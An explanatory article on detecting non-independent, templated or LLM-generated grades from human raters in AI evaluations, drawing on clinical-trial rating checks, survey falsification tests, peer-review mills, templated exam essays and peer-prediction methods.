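Some teams settle their grades together to get the best judgement on each case. *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program* describes how raters wrote up each participant's symptoms and then agreed on the ratings in conference calls. This is a sensible way to decide whether someone qualifies for a study. If A and B did the same and recorded only the agreed grades, they would match on nearly everything, including the hardest items.

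When two graders discuss their labels, the records often show it. The edit history may show a burst of changes after a call, with grader A switching to B's label on some responses and B switching to A's on others. If only B's labels changed, and always to match A's, it is more likely that B copied A or simply deferred.

Later corrections can also raise agreement. *Beyond fabrication*, the October 2026 study of papers written by AI research agents, reports agreement before and after such corrections. Two annotators labelled 48 numerical claims according to whether the agents' files supported them. The second worked without seeing the first's labels; the first was in the room but made no comments. A later AI-assisted review found that four of the first annotator's labels broke the written rules, and the annotator changed them.

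In all four cases the second annotator had already chosen the new label. Agreement therefore rose from 41 of 48 claims to 45, and kappa from 0.75 to 0.89. When the researchers counted only whether each claim was traceable, kappa rose from 0.83 to 0.96. The abstract gives only the 0.89, but the paper explains the revisions and gives both sets of figures. The earlier figures are better evidence of how closely two people agreed on their own, while the later ones describe the corrected labels.

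The same study would fail a crude self-agreement check, because the two annotators seem to have agreed with each other more than the first annotator agreed with themselves. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, kappa was only 0.56. But these claims were very few and came from an earlier sample that the researchers had used to work out the labelling rules. Clearer rules could easily have made the later labels more consistent.

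### Removing disagreements before release

Researchers sometimes drop items on which raters disagree because they want a clean set of labels. Lee, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *PlagBench*, had three people grade each of a large number of AI-written texts, then removed the texts with low agreement. The share of labels on which all three agreed rose as follows:

| Type of text | Before removal | After removal |
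|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 51.6% | 88.0% |
| Summaries | 75.3% | 85.8% |
| Texts written not to copy the source | 87.2% | 95.0% |

The removal left Lee and colleagues with fewer than half of the paraphrases. They report both sets of figures, but a reader who saw only the second set might think that people find paraphrases easy to judge.

In the invented study, suppose A and B originally graded 230 responses and agreed on 190, or 83%. If the coordinator dropped 30 of their 40 disagreements, the published set would have 200 responses and 95% agreement. Missing item numbers would be a clue, and the assignment logs should show all 230 responses. Dropping disagreements would explain most of the high agreement but not all of the shared errors. If A and B each made 15 errors on the dropped responses, A originally made 35 errors and B made 33. We should then expect about five shared errors among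 the 230 responses, still far fewer than the 14 they share.

Removing raters can also make agreement look unusually close. If the researchers hired six people and kept the two who agreed best, those two will look unusually close even if all six worked alone. Payment logs may name raters who are missing from the published data. The investigator can then ask for their grades and whether the researchers set the removal rule in advance.

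### Telling the causes apart

Several innocent causes may apply at once, and B could have copied even with excellent training and a detailed rubric. An investigator can separate many of these possibilities by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the close agreement persists.

A and B could separately grade 100 new responses, half similar to the training examples and half of a different kind. If training explains their agreement, they should still agree closely on the familiar half but less closely on the other. If B had been copying A and can no longer do so, agreement should fall on both halves. Fifty items in each half would be just about enough, since a pair whose true agreement rate is 83% would match on 47 or more of 50 only about 2% of the time.

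**Raters trained separately.** C and D could learn the rubric from the same materials in different sessions, then grade the original 200 responses. If they agree with each other, and with A and B, as closely as A and B agree, the rubric or the responses are the likely cause. If only A and B agree that closely, the cause is something they share. Another person who attended A and B's training session but worked elsewhere could help show whether the session was the cause.

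To test whether a flawed rubric explains the errors A and B share, the investigator could randomly assign new raters, as Röttger and colleagues did, to use either the original rubric or a version with the suspected flaw corrected. If most raters with the original rubric repeat the shared errors and most with the corrected version avoid them, the flaw explains those errors. Having only A and B regrade would be less useful, because if A had followed a bad rule and B had copied A, correcting the rule could remove both raters' errors and make B look innocent.

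**Matters the rubric leaves open.** Even detailed guidelines have gaps that raters must fill with their own judgement. Suppose the invented rubric says that any threat deserves a severity of 4 or 5 but doesn't explain how to choose. If A and B each give a 4 to 80% of 30 threats and a 5 to the rest, they should match on about 68% of them by chance, and on 29 or more only about once in 7,000 times. Some threats really are worse than others, which makes honest matches more common, so the investigator should check how often other pairs match on the same 30. The rubric can't explain matches on a choice it doesn't cover, but shared training or a discussion still could.

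### Which causes leave the grades usable

Even an innocent explanation can mean that the grades are wrong, or that the researchers can no longer cite agreement as support for them.

| Cause | Are the grades valid? | Is the agreement independent evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Yes, if the examples had the right answers | Yes, except on items discussed in training |
| Very specific rubric | Yes, if its rules capture the harm in question | Yes, but mainly that people can follow the rules |
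| Flawed rubric | Not on the items the bad rule affects | Raters worked separately, but agreement says little about accuracy |
| Qualifying test | Yes, if the test had the right answers | Only for the kind of person who passes |
| Easy or lopsided items | Yes | Yes, but weak |
| Shared hard items | Often not, on those items | Yes |
| Grades shown in advance | Possibly | No |
| Discussion before recording | Often, and perhaps better than the first grades | No |
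| Removal of disagreements | Usually, for the items that remain | No, because the researchers selected for it |

Raters' grades are not independent if the raters were shown grades in advance or discussed their grades before recording them, and this can happen without anyone being dishonest. A paper that calls such grades independent still needs correcting, even if the writer didn't know how the raters had worked.

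Pre-filled LLM labels are a borderline case. Graders A and B may not have seen each other's grades, so their grading was independent in the strict sense. But if both started from the same LLM suggestions, their agreement may reflect those suggestions more than the responses they graded.

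## Finding repeated score patterns and reused comments

Templated grades are easier to find by checking one rater's own work, first the scores and then the rationales, than by comparing raters. If only B used a template, such as giving every response a 2, a comparison with A would show a lot of disagreement but wouldn't reveal the template. Most of these checks need only one rater's grades, so they also suit a study with a single rater.

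### Runs and repeating sequences

The simplest template is one grade for everything. Repeating a grade can be honest. A strict psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave 332 of 360 responses a 2 and could explain why. A better test is whether the grade changes when the responses clearly differ. If B gave a 2 to both a working recipe for poison and a polite refusal in the invented set, B needs a very good explanation.

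Long runs of one grade occur by chance more often than most people expect. B labelled 158 of the 200 invented responses "not harmful". If the responses came in random order, B would more often than not have at least 16 of those labels in a row. Severity scores are more useful for checking runs. Suppose B gave a 1 to 40% of the responses, a 2 to 35%, a 3 to 10%, a 4 to 10% and a 5 to 5%. Chance would produce a run of fifteen 1s in about one in 8,000 such studies.

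The investigator needs the scores in the order B gave them, which may not be the order of the item numbers. The investigator also needs to know how the coordinator arranged the responses. If they were sorted by topic, fifteen plain refusals might come in a row and each deserve a 1.

A repeating sequence, such as 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 typed over and over, is harder to see because it contains no long runs and its mean looks normal. To find this one, the investigator can compare each score with the score five places earlier. With B's mix of scores, unrelated scores match about 30% of the time, while scores from a repeated block of five always match. The investigator won't know the length of the block, so they should try every gap from 1 to about 50. Two or three of those gaps will probably look slightly unusual by chance.

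Clinical researchers have used real ratings to set limits for patterns like these. *Outlier response pattern checks to improve measurement* draws on almost 25,000 ratings on a ten-item depression scale. It flags a rating if, for example, more than five items in a row have the same score or at least eight scores are odd. *Outlier-response pattern checks to improve measurement* (2021), a separate study of schizophrenia ratings, takes the same approach with 122,000 ratings from 29 drug trials. The limits depend on the scale and the patients, so they would not suit grades of chatbot responses, but an evaluator with enough past grading data could derive new ones. Ratings outside the limits are rare, but they may still be correct.

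### Identical scores in schizophrenia trials

Raters often give each item several scores, and the whole set of scores can repeat from one item to another. The best measurements of this come from trials of schizophrenia drugs. At each visit, a clinician interviews the patient and fills in the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), scoring 30 symptoms, such as delusions and anxiety, from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). A clinician could skip the interview and copy the scores from the last visit, so monitors look for visits where all 30 scores match those from the visit before.

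*Error Rates and Data Integrity* (Negash, Capodilupo and colleagues, 2018) lists 24 warning signs in PANSS scores, which an expert working group drew up and ranked by how likely each was to be an error. The top rank, "very probably (or definitely) an error", includes a match with the earlier scores on at least 27 of the 30 symptoms, and a jump from 1 to 7 on a single symptom. Including near matches helps to catch a clinician who copies the earlier scores and then changes one or two.

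Signant Health, which sells monitoring for clinical trials, calls identical ratings a "putative" measure of assessments that were not independent. It funded a comparison, presented in 2023, of nine trials with 3,229 patients. Four had no enhanced monitoring. In the other five, software checked the scores clinicians entered, and reviewers listened to recordings of interviews. All 30 scores matched the previous visit's in 470 of 10,793 instances (4.4%) without enhanced monitoring and in 28 of 9,485 (0.3%) with it.

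The researchers made the comparison after the trials and did not assign the monitoring at random. The trials had similar designs but may have differed in time, place and patients, and small differences between patients can matter a great deal. If each score independently has a 90% chance of staying the same from one visit to the next, all 30 scores will match with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, without any copying.

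| Chance that one score repeats | Chance that all 30 repeat |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 4.2% |
| 0.95 | 21% |

In this simple model, the whole gap between 4.4% and 0.3% would appear if individual scores repeated 90% of the time in one set of trials and 82% in the other. Real symptoms also tend to stay the same together, which makes full matches more common than the table suggests. Some stability is normal, and *A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* gives correlations of about 0.8 between repeated scores for positive and negative symptoms in 107 patients. But contradictions between a patient's scores also fell, from 5.0% of assessments to 2.6%, and more changeable patients would not explain that. The monitoring probably did make clinicians rate more carefully. It may also have taught a few of them to change a score or two so that their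 ratings no longer matched exactly, even though they still had not interviewed the patient.

Negash and colleagues, most of whom worked for another company in the same business, compared scores recorded on paper with scores entered in an electronic system that checks for inconsistencies. At least one top-ranked warning appeared in 13% of 4,714 paper assessments and 2% of 4,231 electronic ones. Here too, the paper and electronic assessments came from different trials. The poster's text lists identical scores on all items among the most frequent warnings for paper assessments, but its table gives their rate as 0%, so its figures for individual warnings are hard to rely on.

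Identical ratings cluster in the same patients. In *Identical Ratings Are An Early Marker of Data Quality Issues*, Kott and Daniel (2015) looked at 4,761 patients in ten trials. Their employer, the trial services company Bracket, financed the work. For 440 patients, the scores just before treatment exactly matched those from the screening visit. Of these patients, 56% had another identical pair later in the trial, compared with 12% of the rest. Kott and Daniel call this finding highly concerning. A clinician who copies scores once may well do it again, but a patient whose symptoms don't change will also keep producing identical ratings, so the clustering alone can't distinguish copying from stable symptoms. It would help to know whether the same clinicians also repeat scores for their other patients.

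In AI evaluations, the closest parallel is a rater who grades two versions of a chatbot on the same requests. If the two versions give nearly the same answers, their rows of scores for the same request should often match. Rows for unrelated requests should match less often, though still more often than one might guess. Suppose raters in a larger version of the invented study score each of the 200 responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, and any two responses have a 40% chance of getting the same score on each quality. About 13 of the 19,900 pairs of responses should match on all eight qualities by chance. If B pasted one row under 40 responses, those 40 alone would add 780 matching pairs.

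How suspicious a repeated row is also depends on the scores in it. A grader would naturally give eight 1s to a plain refusal, so that row may appear dozens of times in honest grading. It would be much stranger if B gave 3, 1, 4, 2, 2, 5, 1, 3 to six unrelated responses.

### Nearly identical rows and the percentage match

Someone who expects a check for exact duplicates can change a few scores in each copied row. Survey researchers face the same problem when interviewers copy a real interview to fill their quota. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) point out in *Don't Get Duped* that copying real answers helps a cheat because it preserves the expected relationships between answers. Checks for people who give the same answer throughout won't catch these copies either.

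Kuriakose and Robbins therefore calculated a maximum percentage match for every respondent. If respondent 1 gave the same answers as respondent 2 on 75% of the questions and as respondent 3 on 25%, respondent 1's maximum is 75%. They treated a maximum above 85% as suspicious, and a survey as probably containing falsified data if more than 5% of its respondents exceeded 85%. Nearly one in five of the surveys they examined failed this test. The collection contained 1,008 national surveys and more than 1.2 million observations, according to *Can you trust international surveys* (2016).

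The 85% threshold came from simulations by Kuriakose and Robbins, according to *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016). They generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, apparently with both answers equally likely. The average maximum match was 66%, and none exceeded 85%. They then checked two long-running American surveys, where fewer than 0.05% of respondents were above 85%.

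Simmons and colleagues wrote their reply for the Pew Research Center, a polling organization with an obvious interest in the outcome, since Kuriakose and Robbins had examined some of its international surveys. But their main objection is mathematical, and anyone can check it. Near matches can be common even when exact matches are very rare. If two people have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions, they have a less than 1% chance of agreeing on all 100, but a more than 99% chance of agreeing on at least 85.

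Real questions also rarely split people evenly. Simmons and colleagues repeated the simulation with 1,000 respondents but let the share answering "yes" vary at random between questions, and the results were very different. In the median survey, 91% of respondents were above the 85% line with 20 questions, and 15% were with 60 questions. The number of matches also rose with fewer answer options and with more respondents, because a larger sample gives each person more potential matches.

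Similar people can also give closely matching answers. In a Pew telephone survey about religion, Simmons and colleagues found that 39% of Mormons, 33% of atheists and 31% of Southern Baptists matched another member of their group on more than 85% of 41 questions, compared with only 1% of Jewish respondents. Fraud is an unlikely explanation because monitored call centres collected the interviews and the samples from each of the three firms gave similar overall results.

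Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85% was "not a magic number" and that a flagged survey isn't necessarily fraudulent. He also reported that the method had helped the Arab Barometer, the survey project he directs, identify a small group of fabricated interviews, and had led another project to discover that it had published the wrong file. Pew's reply shows that 85% can't serve as a general threshold, but not that the surveys above it were sound. The one-in-five estimate is best read as the share of surveys that deserved a closer look.

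The threshold would be useless for most AI evaluations. With eight qualities, a match above 85% means the same score on at least seven. Under the same assumptions as before, each response would have roughly an 80% chance of matching some other response that closely, so most honestly scored rows would be flagged. The percentage match is more useful for comparing raters who scored the same responses. If B's average maximum is 97% and nine other raters range from 80 to 86%, B's figure is hard to attribute to the responses or the rubric. B may still just rarely use the middle of the scale, which should be visible in B's scores.

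### Measuring overlap between rationales

Rationales can be more revealing than scores because there are so many ways to phrase a reason. Sorting the rationales alphabetically makes exact copies easy to find. To find near copies, an investigator can break each rationale into overlapping sequences of words (n-grams or shingles) and count how many two rationales share.

Suppose B wrote these two rationales in the invented study:

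- Item 31: "the response refuses politely and offers safer advice"
- Item 84: "the response refuses politely and offers a helpline"

Each has eight words and therefore six sequences of three words. Four sequences appear in both: "the response refuses", "response refuses politely", "refuses politely and" and "politely and offers". Two more appear only in the rationale for item 31 and two only in the one for item 84, which makes eight different sequences in all. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of different ones:

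Jaccard similarity = 4 / 8 = 0.5

A similarity of 1 means the two texts contain the same set of sequences, and 0 means they have none in common. The result depends on the length of the sequences. If B had changed only "refuses" to "declines" in the rationale for item 31, the old and new versions would share three of their nine distinct three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.33, but seven of their nine distinct words, or 0.78. Long sequences suit long texts, where they pick out pasted passages. For rationales of eight or ten words, it is probably best to try single words, pairs and triples.

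Two hundred rationales make only 19,900 pairs, which a computer can compare directly. Large collections need a shortcut, and MinHash is a common one. The computer gives every sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, then keeps only the smallest number from each text. In the example, each of the eight sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two rationales keep the same number only if the smallest of the eight belongs to one of the four sequences they share, so the chance of a match is 4/8, which equals the Jaccard similarity. The share of matches across 100 different sets of numbers estimates that similarity, typically to within about five percentage points.

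Each text is now a list of 100 numbers, but comparing every pair would still be slow. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by cutting each list into blocks and comparing only texts that share at least one identical block. With 20 blocks of five numbers, two texts with a similarity of 0.8 will almost always share a block. Texts with a similarity of 0.5 will share one about 47% of the time, and texts with a similarity of 0.2 less than 1% of the time.

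*Exploratory analysis of text duplication in peer-review reveals peer-review fraud* (Day, 2022) applied this and several other methods to 218,204 comments, or about 24 billion pairs, by reviewers for 19 journals. Only 357 of 62,794 reviewer accounts had fully or partly duplicated another account's comments, and 47 of these formed one large cluster. Day assumes that a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of fake papers, controlled the cluster. Spot checks found that editors had rejected some of the papers these accounts reviewed because they suspected that a mill had submitted them.

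Day also searched for shared sentences with the same typing or language mistake, since two people are very unlikely to independently make the same mistake in the same sentence. If A and B both wrote "mentions the adress, reads as a threat" under item 57, one probably copied the other, unless the grading form supplied the sentence.

### Rubric wording and reused judgement

Honest rationales often share wording because they draw on the same rubric. If the invented rubric defines a severity of 1 as "refuses and offers a safe alternative", B may reasonably write those words under 60 refusals. Day had to exclude four journals from the analysis because their reviewers often copied the journal's standard questions into their comments. Other innocent matches included stock phrases such as "This is an interesting paper" and documents that staff had made for training.

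The investigator should therefore remove the rubric's phrases and any text supplied by the form from every rationale, then compare what is left. Often nothing will be left, which is a weakness in the rationale but not evidence of a false grade, particularly if the instructions asked for a brief reason. Any remaining words matter more, and the investigator should mainly check whether they are specific to that response. For example, "mentions the address" fits item 57 and few others, while "somewhat concerning in tone" would fit almost any response.

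A matching test makes this less subjective. The investigator shows someone who hasn't seen the grades one of a rater's rationales and five responses, including the one it was supposed to describe, and asks which response it belongs to. The rater should have given all five the same score, so that the rationale's severity doesn't help identify the response. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, or for about 10 of 50 rationales. If the person correctly matches 41 of A's 50 rationales but only 13 of B's, there is little sign that B's rationales describe particular responses, because guessing would match 13 or more about 19% of the time. Plain refusals are a poor choice for this test because even a careful rater may have nothing specific to write about them.

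Wrong details in a rationale are stronger evidence of reuse than missing ones. If a grader wrote "mentions the address" under a response that contains no address, the grader may have pasted the sentence from another item. One such mistake could also be a slip or a shifted row in the spreadsheet. If a row shifted, the next few rationales should also be misplaced, and moving them all up or down by one row should make them fit.

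Comparing the rationales with the scores also helps. If grader B wrote "refuses politely, low risk" under 30 responses and scored them anywhere from 1 to 5, that comment can't explain all of the scores, so they need a separate check.

However, details don't guarantee that a person judged the item. B could use a template such as "asks about ___, refuses, low risk" and fill in the topic from the user's request without reading the response. A language model could supply much richer details. The investigator should look for details that come from the response and explain the grade.

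### Boilerplate in peer reviews

Peer review closely resembles grading with rationales, because reviewers are supposed to read a particular paper and give reasons for their verdict. Some reviewers paste the same remarks into one report after another. *Bad smells in reviewers' reports?* (Hubert, Cabanac and Labbé, 2024) quotes an early example of 85 very similar reports in 23 MDPI journals, which used a standard text regardless of the manuscript's topic.

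*Gaming the peer review system* describes a "review mill" in research on gynaecological cancers, a network whose members wrote generic reports and told authors to cite the members' own work. The researchers came across one such report by chance and searched the internet for its stock sentences, such as "Methodology is accurate and conclusions are supported by the data analysis". They found 195 reports on 170 articles with identical or very similar wording. Of these reports, 186 recommended at least one article by the reviewer or another member of the network, and 142 articles gained some or all of the suggested citations.

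The sentence about methodology would fit nearly any competent paper, so its appearance in two reports would mean little. For 59 of the reports, the researchers also found a second review of the same article. Those second reviews rarely contained stock wording or requests to cite the reviewer's own work, so the articles hadn't prompted the wording or the requests. An investigator can make the same check on B's rationales by seeing whether other raters used similar sentences for the same responses. The reviewers also had something to gain from the citations, which makes innocent repetition less likely. A rater paid per item might also gain from pasting comments, but so would an honest rater who wanted to save typing.

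Some overlap is common even among ordinary reviews. Labbé, Hubert and colleagues, in *Evidence of Use of Template-Based Peer Review Reports*, examined 148,159 reports from four collections. Depending on the collection, between 8 and 12% of reports shared a sequence of at least ten terms with another report, not counting very common words such as "the". Only about 0.5 to 1.3% were highly similar to another report overall. A reader who treated every such shared sequence as a sign of a mill would accuse roughly ten times too many reviewers, and probably more, since some of the highly similar reports may be legitimate too.

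### Templated essays in the Pearson Test of English

People also disagree about what counts as a template. The best evidence comes from the Pearson Test of English, an exam that many people take to qualify for study, work or residence abroad. Some candidates try to fool the software that scores the essays by memorizing an essay with gaps and filling in the topic on the day. One template opens with a "colossal upsurge" in the number of people who hold a certain belief, which the candidate fills in.

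Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, report how two readings of each of 4,000 essays compared:

| | Second reading: template | Second reading: no template | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading: template | 2,392 | 467 | 2,859 |
| First reading: no template | 443 | 698 | 1,141 |
| Total | 2,835 | 1,165 | 4,000 |

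The readings agreed on 77.25% of the essays, but kappa was only 0.446. Many candidates started with a template and added a good deal of their own writing, and readers differed on how much borrowed text was too much. Samant and colleagues therefore prefer three levels (little or none, some, and significant) to a yes-or-no label.

Readers also tended to give a candidate the benefit of the doubt when they first met a template. They recognized it only after seeing almost the same language several times, and by then they had passed earlier essays that used it. An investigator who reads B's rationales once, in order, is likely to make the same mistake. It is better to group similar rationales before judging any of them, and to have two people classify them independently.

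Samant and colleagues also built software to find templated essays. It compares short stretches of each essay with a list of known templates and with the exam question, allowing for small changes in spelling, and counts the words that match neither, which the candidate probably wrote. The same count would work for rationales, with the rubric in place of the exam question and B's most repeated phrases as the list of templates.

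In a test on 106 essays, the software flagged 32 of the 55 that human readers had marked as significantly templated and none of the other 51. Samant and colleagues had set it to avoid false accusations, which partly explains why it missed 23. Some of those essays used templates that weren't on its list, and in others the human readers had been stricter than the software.

After Pearson began using the software, its detection rate fell steadily. Samant and colleagues checked recent essays and social media and found that candidates had moved to new templates. Each software update raised the detection rate again, until word spread and candidates changed their templates. Raters who know that a coordinator checks for repeated sentences could adapt similarly, most easily by asking a language model to reword the same rationale for every response.

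## Detecting grades produced by a language model

Some raters have a language model choose the grade as well as write the rationale. Cox (2026) reported on this in the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, using internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on improving OpenAI's models. According to one document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

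The rules in the documents forbid contractors to use AI. Those who check others' work may not use it either, not even Grammarly or AI translation. They also may not use AI detection tools, which one document calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Two of the three contractors said people had lost work for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught among thousands. A contractor who admitted using AI shared what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which two of the contractors worked for, said its contracts prohibit using LLMs to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

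Mercor has confirmed the ban, but we don't know how often contractors break it. The contractors spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press, so outsiders can't check their accounts, and "tons" is too vague to establish a rate. Employers may also have wrongly removed some people. International Business Times notes that the report includes no detailed public reply from OpenAI.

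### How often raters use language models

Most measurements of LLM use come from crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and trained software to recognize ChatGPT's summaries. The software classed 21 of the 46 summaries as LLM-written at its ordinary threshold and 15 at a stricter one. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the task a month later on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and estimated that about a third of summaries were LLM-written. The researchers chose the task partly because LLMs do it easily, so workers may use LLMs less for other tasks.

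For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran an ordinary survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants whose copying and pasting suggested LLM use, or who said they had used AI. These were 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk, but Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any of them had used an LLM. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

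The newest estimate is much lower and is the only one of these based on people's chatbot conversations. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat histories and records of completed studies donated by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. An LLM checked whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer while the worker had the study open. ChatGPT had done so in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

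| Study | Platform and task | Estimated LLM use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, first study | Mechanical Turk, 46 summaries | 33 to 46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | Prolific, 168 summaries | 33 to 35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, 50 people taking a short survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 49 people taking the same survey | 84% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, 712,930 submissions of many kinds | 1% |

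The 1% estimate could be too low or too high. It counts only ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average worker does. The estimate also comes from short research studies on one platform, and someone paid to grade 200 long chatbot responses may be more tempted to use a chatbot.

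An average is a poor guide to any particular rater anyway. Of the 408 workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Even those 21 used it on only about 5 or 6% of their submissions, judging by how much the overall rate falls without them. If B were a heavy user, though, the invented study would have a problem with half its data.

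A payment log may show that a grader exists and submitted 200 grades, but it can't show that the grader chose them. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for the others. Sehgal and colleagues also confirmed 60 cases of AI use in which the study's instructions had explicitly banned it and the researchers had either approved or rejected payment. The workers were paid in all 60.

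### Why labels need their own method

A label such as "harmful" has no writing style, so software that looks for AI-written text can't assess it. Prolific's optional LLM detector, for example, checks only open-ended answers. This leaves a large gap, since about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found included ratings, choices or exact answers.

Agreement between raters is not a reliable way to detect LLM grades. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM can replace one annotator without significantly changing the group's Krippendorff's alpha. If an LLM passes, the substitution won't show up in alpha. Two raters who consult the same LLM may even agree with each other more than any other pair does, which makes them look like the most reliable raters in the study.

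Browser records can help detect grades produced by a language model, but a worker may use a chatbot during a task for something unrelated to the grading. Workers sent ChatGPT a message during 12,564 of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues examined, but ChatGPT contributed to an answer in only 57% of those.

### Peer prediction

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict other people's, without using the correct answers. The adapted version measures what two workers' answers still have in common after accounting for an LLM's answers. Two people who both read a response may both report a threat that the LLM missed, which could not happen if one of them had pasted in the LLM's label.

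For two labels, the method works like this:

1. Have an LLM label the items, then group the items by its label.
2. Take an item the worker graded and pick another worker who graded it. Add a point if their labels match.
3. Pick a random item from the same group that the other worker graded. Subtract a point if the first worker's label for the original item matches the other worker's label for this one.
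4. Repeat for all the worker's items, average the results within each group, and combine the groups according to their size.

The third step corrects for chance agreement, much as kappa does, but separately within each group.

Suppose an LLM labels 150 of the 200 invented responses "not harmful". A and a third rater, C, read all 150 and each label 30 of them harmful, including 18 of the same ones. They agree on 126, or 84%. If their labels were unrelated, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%. Now suppose B and a fourth rater, D, simply entered the LLM's label every time:

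| Pair | Agreement on the same response | Agreement on different responses | Score in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 84% | 68% | 0.16 |
| A and B | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| B and D | 100% | 100% | 0 |

B and D agree perfectly but score 0, because the LLM's label accounts for all their agreement. In a real study, B's LLM would sometimes give a different label from the investigator's, so B's score would probably not be exactly 0.

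The general formula for what two workers' answers share is:

shared information = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z) × Σ<sub>x,y</sub> |P(x, y | z) − P(x | z) × P(y | z)|

Here z is the LLM's label, and x and y are the two workers' labels. Among items the LLM labeled z, P(x, y | z) is the share that the first worker labeled x and the second labeled y. If the workers' labels are unrelated among items with the same LLM label, this share equals P(x | z) × P(y | z), and the total is 0. For honest workers, the average score from the four steps is proportional to this total. With more than two labels, the method counts two labels as matching if they occur together more often than by chance, so a severity of 4 from one worker and 5 from the other could count as a match.

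### What the method assumes

Zhang and colleagues proved two results, which rely on different assumptions. The first is that no form of cheating can raise a worker's score by more than a small amount. It assumes that the investigator's LLM labels account for nearly everything that a cheater's LLM labels have in common with the truth and with other cheaters' labels. That assumption failed when they tested it, because even two separate runs of the same LLM still had something in common after they had accounted for a third run.

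The second result covers only simple cheating, where a worker judges some items honestly and answers the rest at random or with an LLM's label. It requires that, after accounting for the investigator's LLM, two honest workers have more in common than two LLM users, or an honest worker and an LLM user. This condition generally held when the investigator used the same LLM as the cheaters. If the investigator doesn't know which LLM the cheaters used, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating each worker's score against several LLMs and keeping the lowest.

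Under either assumption, the method is unsuitable for raters who judge an item and then let an LLM change their mind. It also treats items as interchangeable and needs several raters. With only two raters, A and B, both would get about the same score, so a low score would not show which of them had used an LLM.

### How well it identified simulated cheaters

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people recruited through Prolific had rated which of two LLM answers to the same request was better. This second set contained 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two ordinary labellers and two experts.

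Because nobody knew which of the original workers had cheated, if any, the researchers treated them all as honest and replaced a random share with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied an LLM, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed on the rest. The figures below show how often a randomly chosen real worker would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater when GPT-4 supplied the LLM labels, with 0.50 being chance.

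| Task | Plain agreement | Dawid and Skene's model | Peer prediction ignoring the LLM | Peer prediction allowing for the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Comparing LLM answers | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Allowing for the LLM's labels made little difference when raters judged comments but a large difference when they compared LLM answers, which is closest to what raters do in an AI evaluation. It also helped more in the worst cases. Across different mixes of cheaters, the bottom tenth of results for comparing answers were 0.77 or lower with the new method and 0.43 or lower with ordinary peer prediction. Dawid and Skene's model often did better when no cheaters used an LLM, and it works well when only a few do or each uses a different one. The new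 method may not need LLM labels for every item, since labelling half of them was enough for it to beat ordinary peer prediction in most tests.

These results don't justify accusing anyone because of a low score. Some real workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult items or because they had cheated in the original data. The tests also used LLMs that are now old. Zhang and colleagues warn that if LLMs become much better than people at a task, the method could reward shared human mistakes. Careful raters may also score close to 0 if they nearly always agree with a very accurate LLM, because they then have little in common beyond its labels.

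### A rater who repeats an LLM's mistakes

An investigator with expert reference labels can more simply look for errors that B shares with an LLM but not with A.

The K-index can also be calculated with an LLM as the suspected source. In another invented version of the study, an LLM grader gets 20 of the 200 responses wrong. B gives the same wrong label on 17 of them and makes two other mistakes, so B is right on 90.5% of the responses but matches the LLM on 97.5%. Five other raters each repeat between 4 and 8 of the LLM's 20 errors, or 30% on average. If B had a 30% chance of repeating each error, the chance of repeating at least 17 would be about 1 in 1.8 million.

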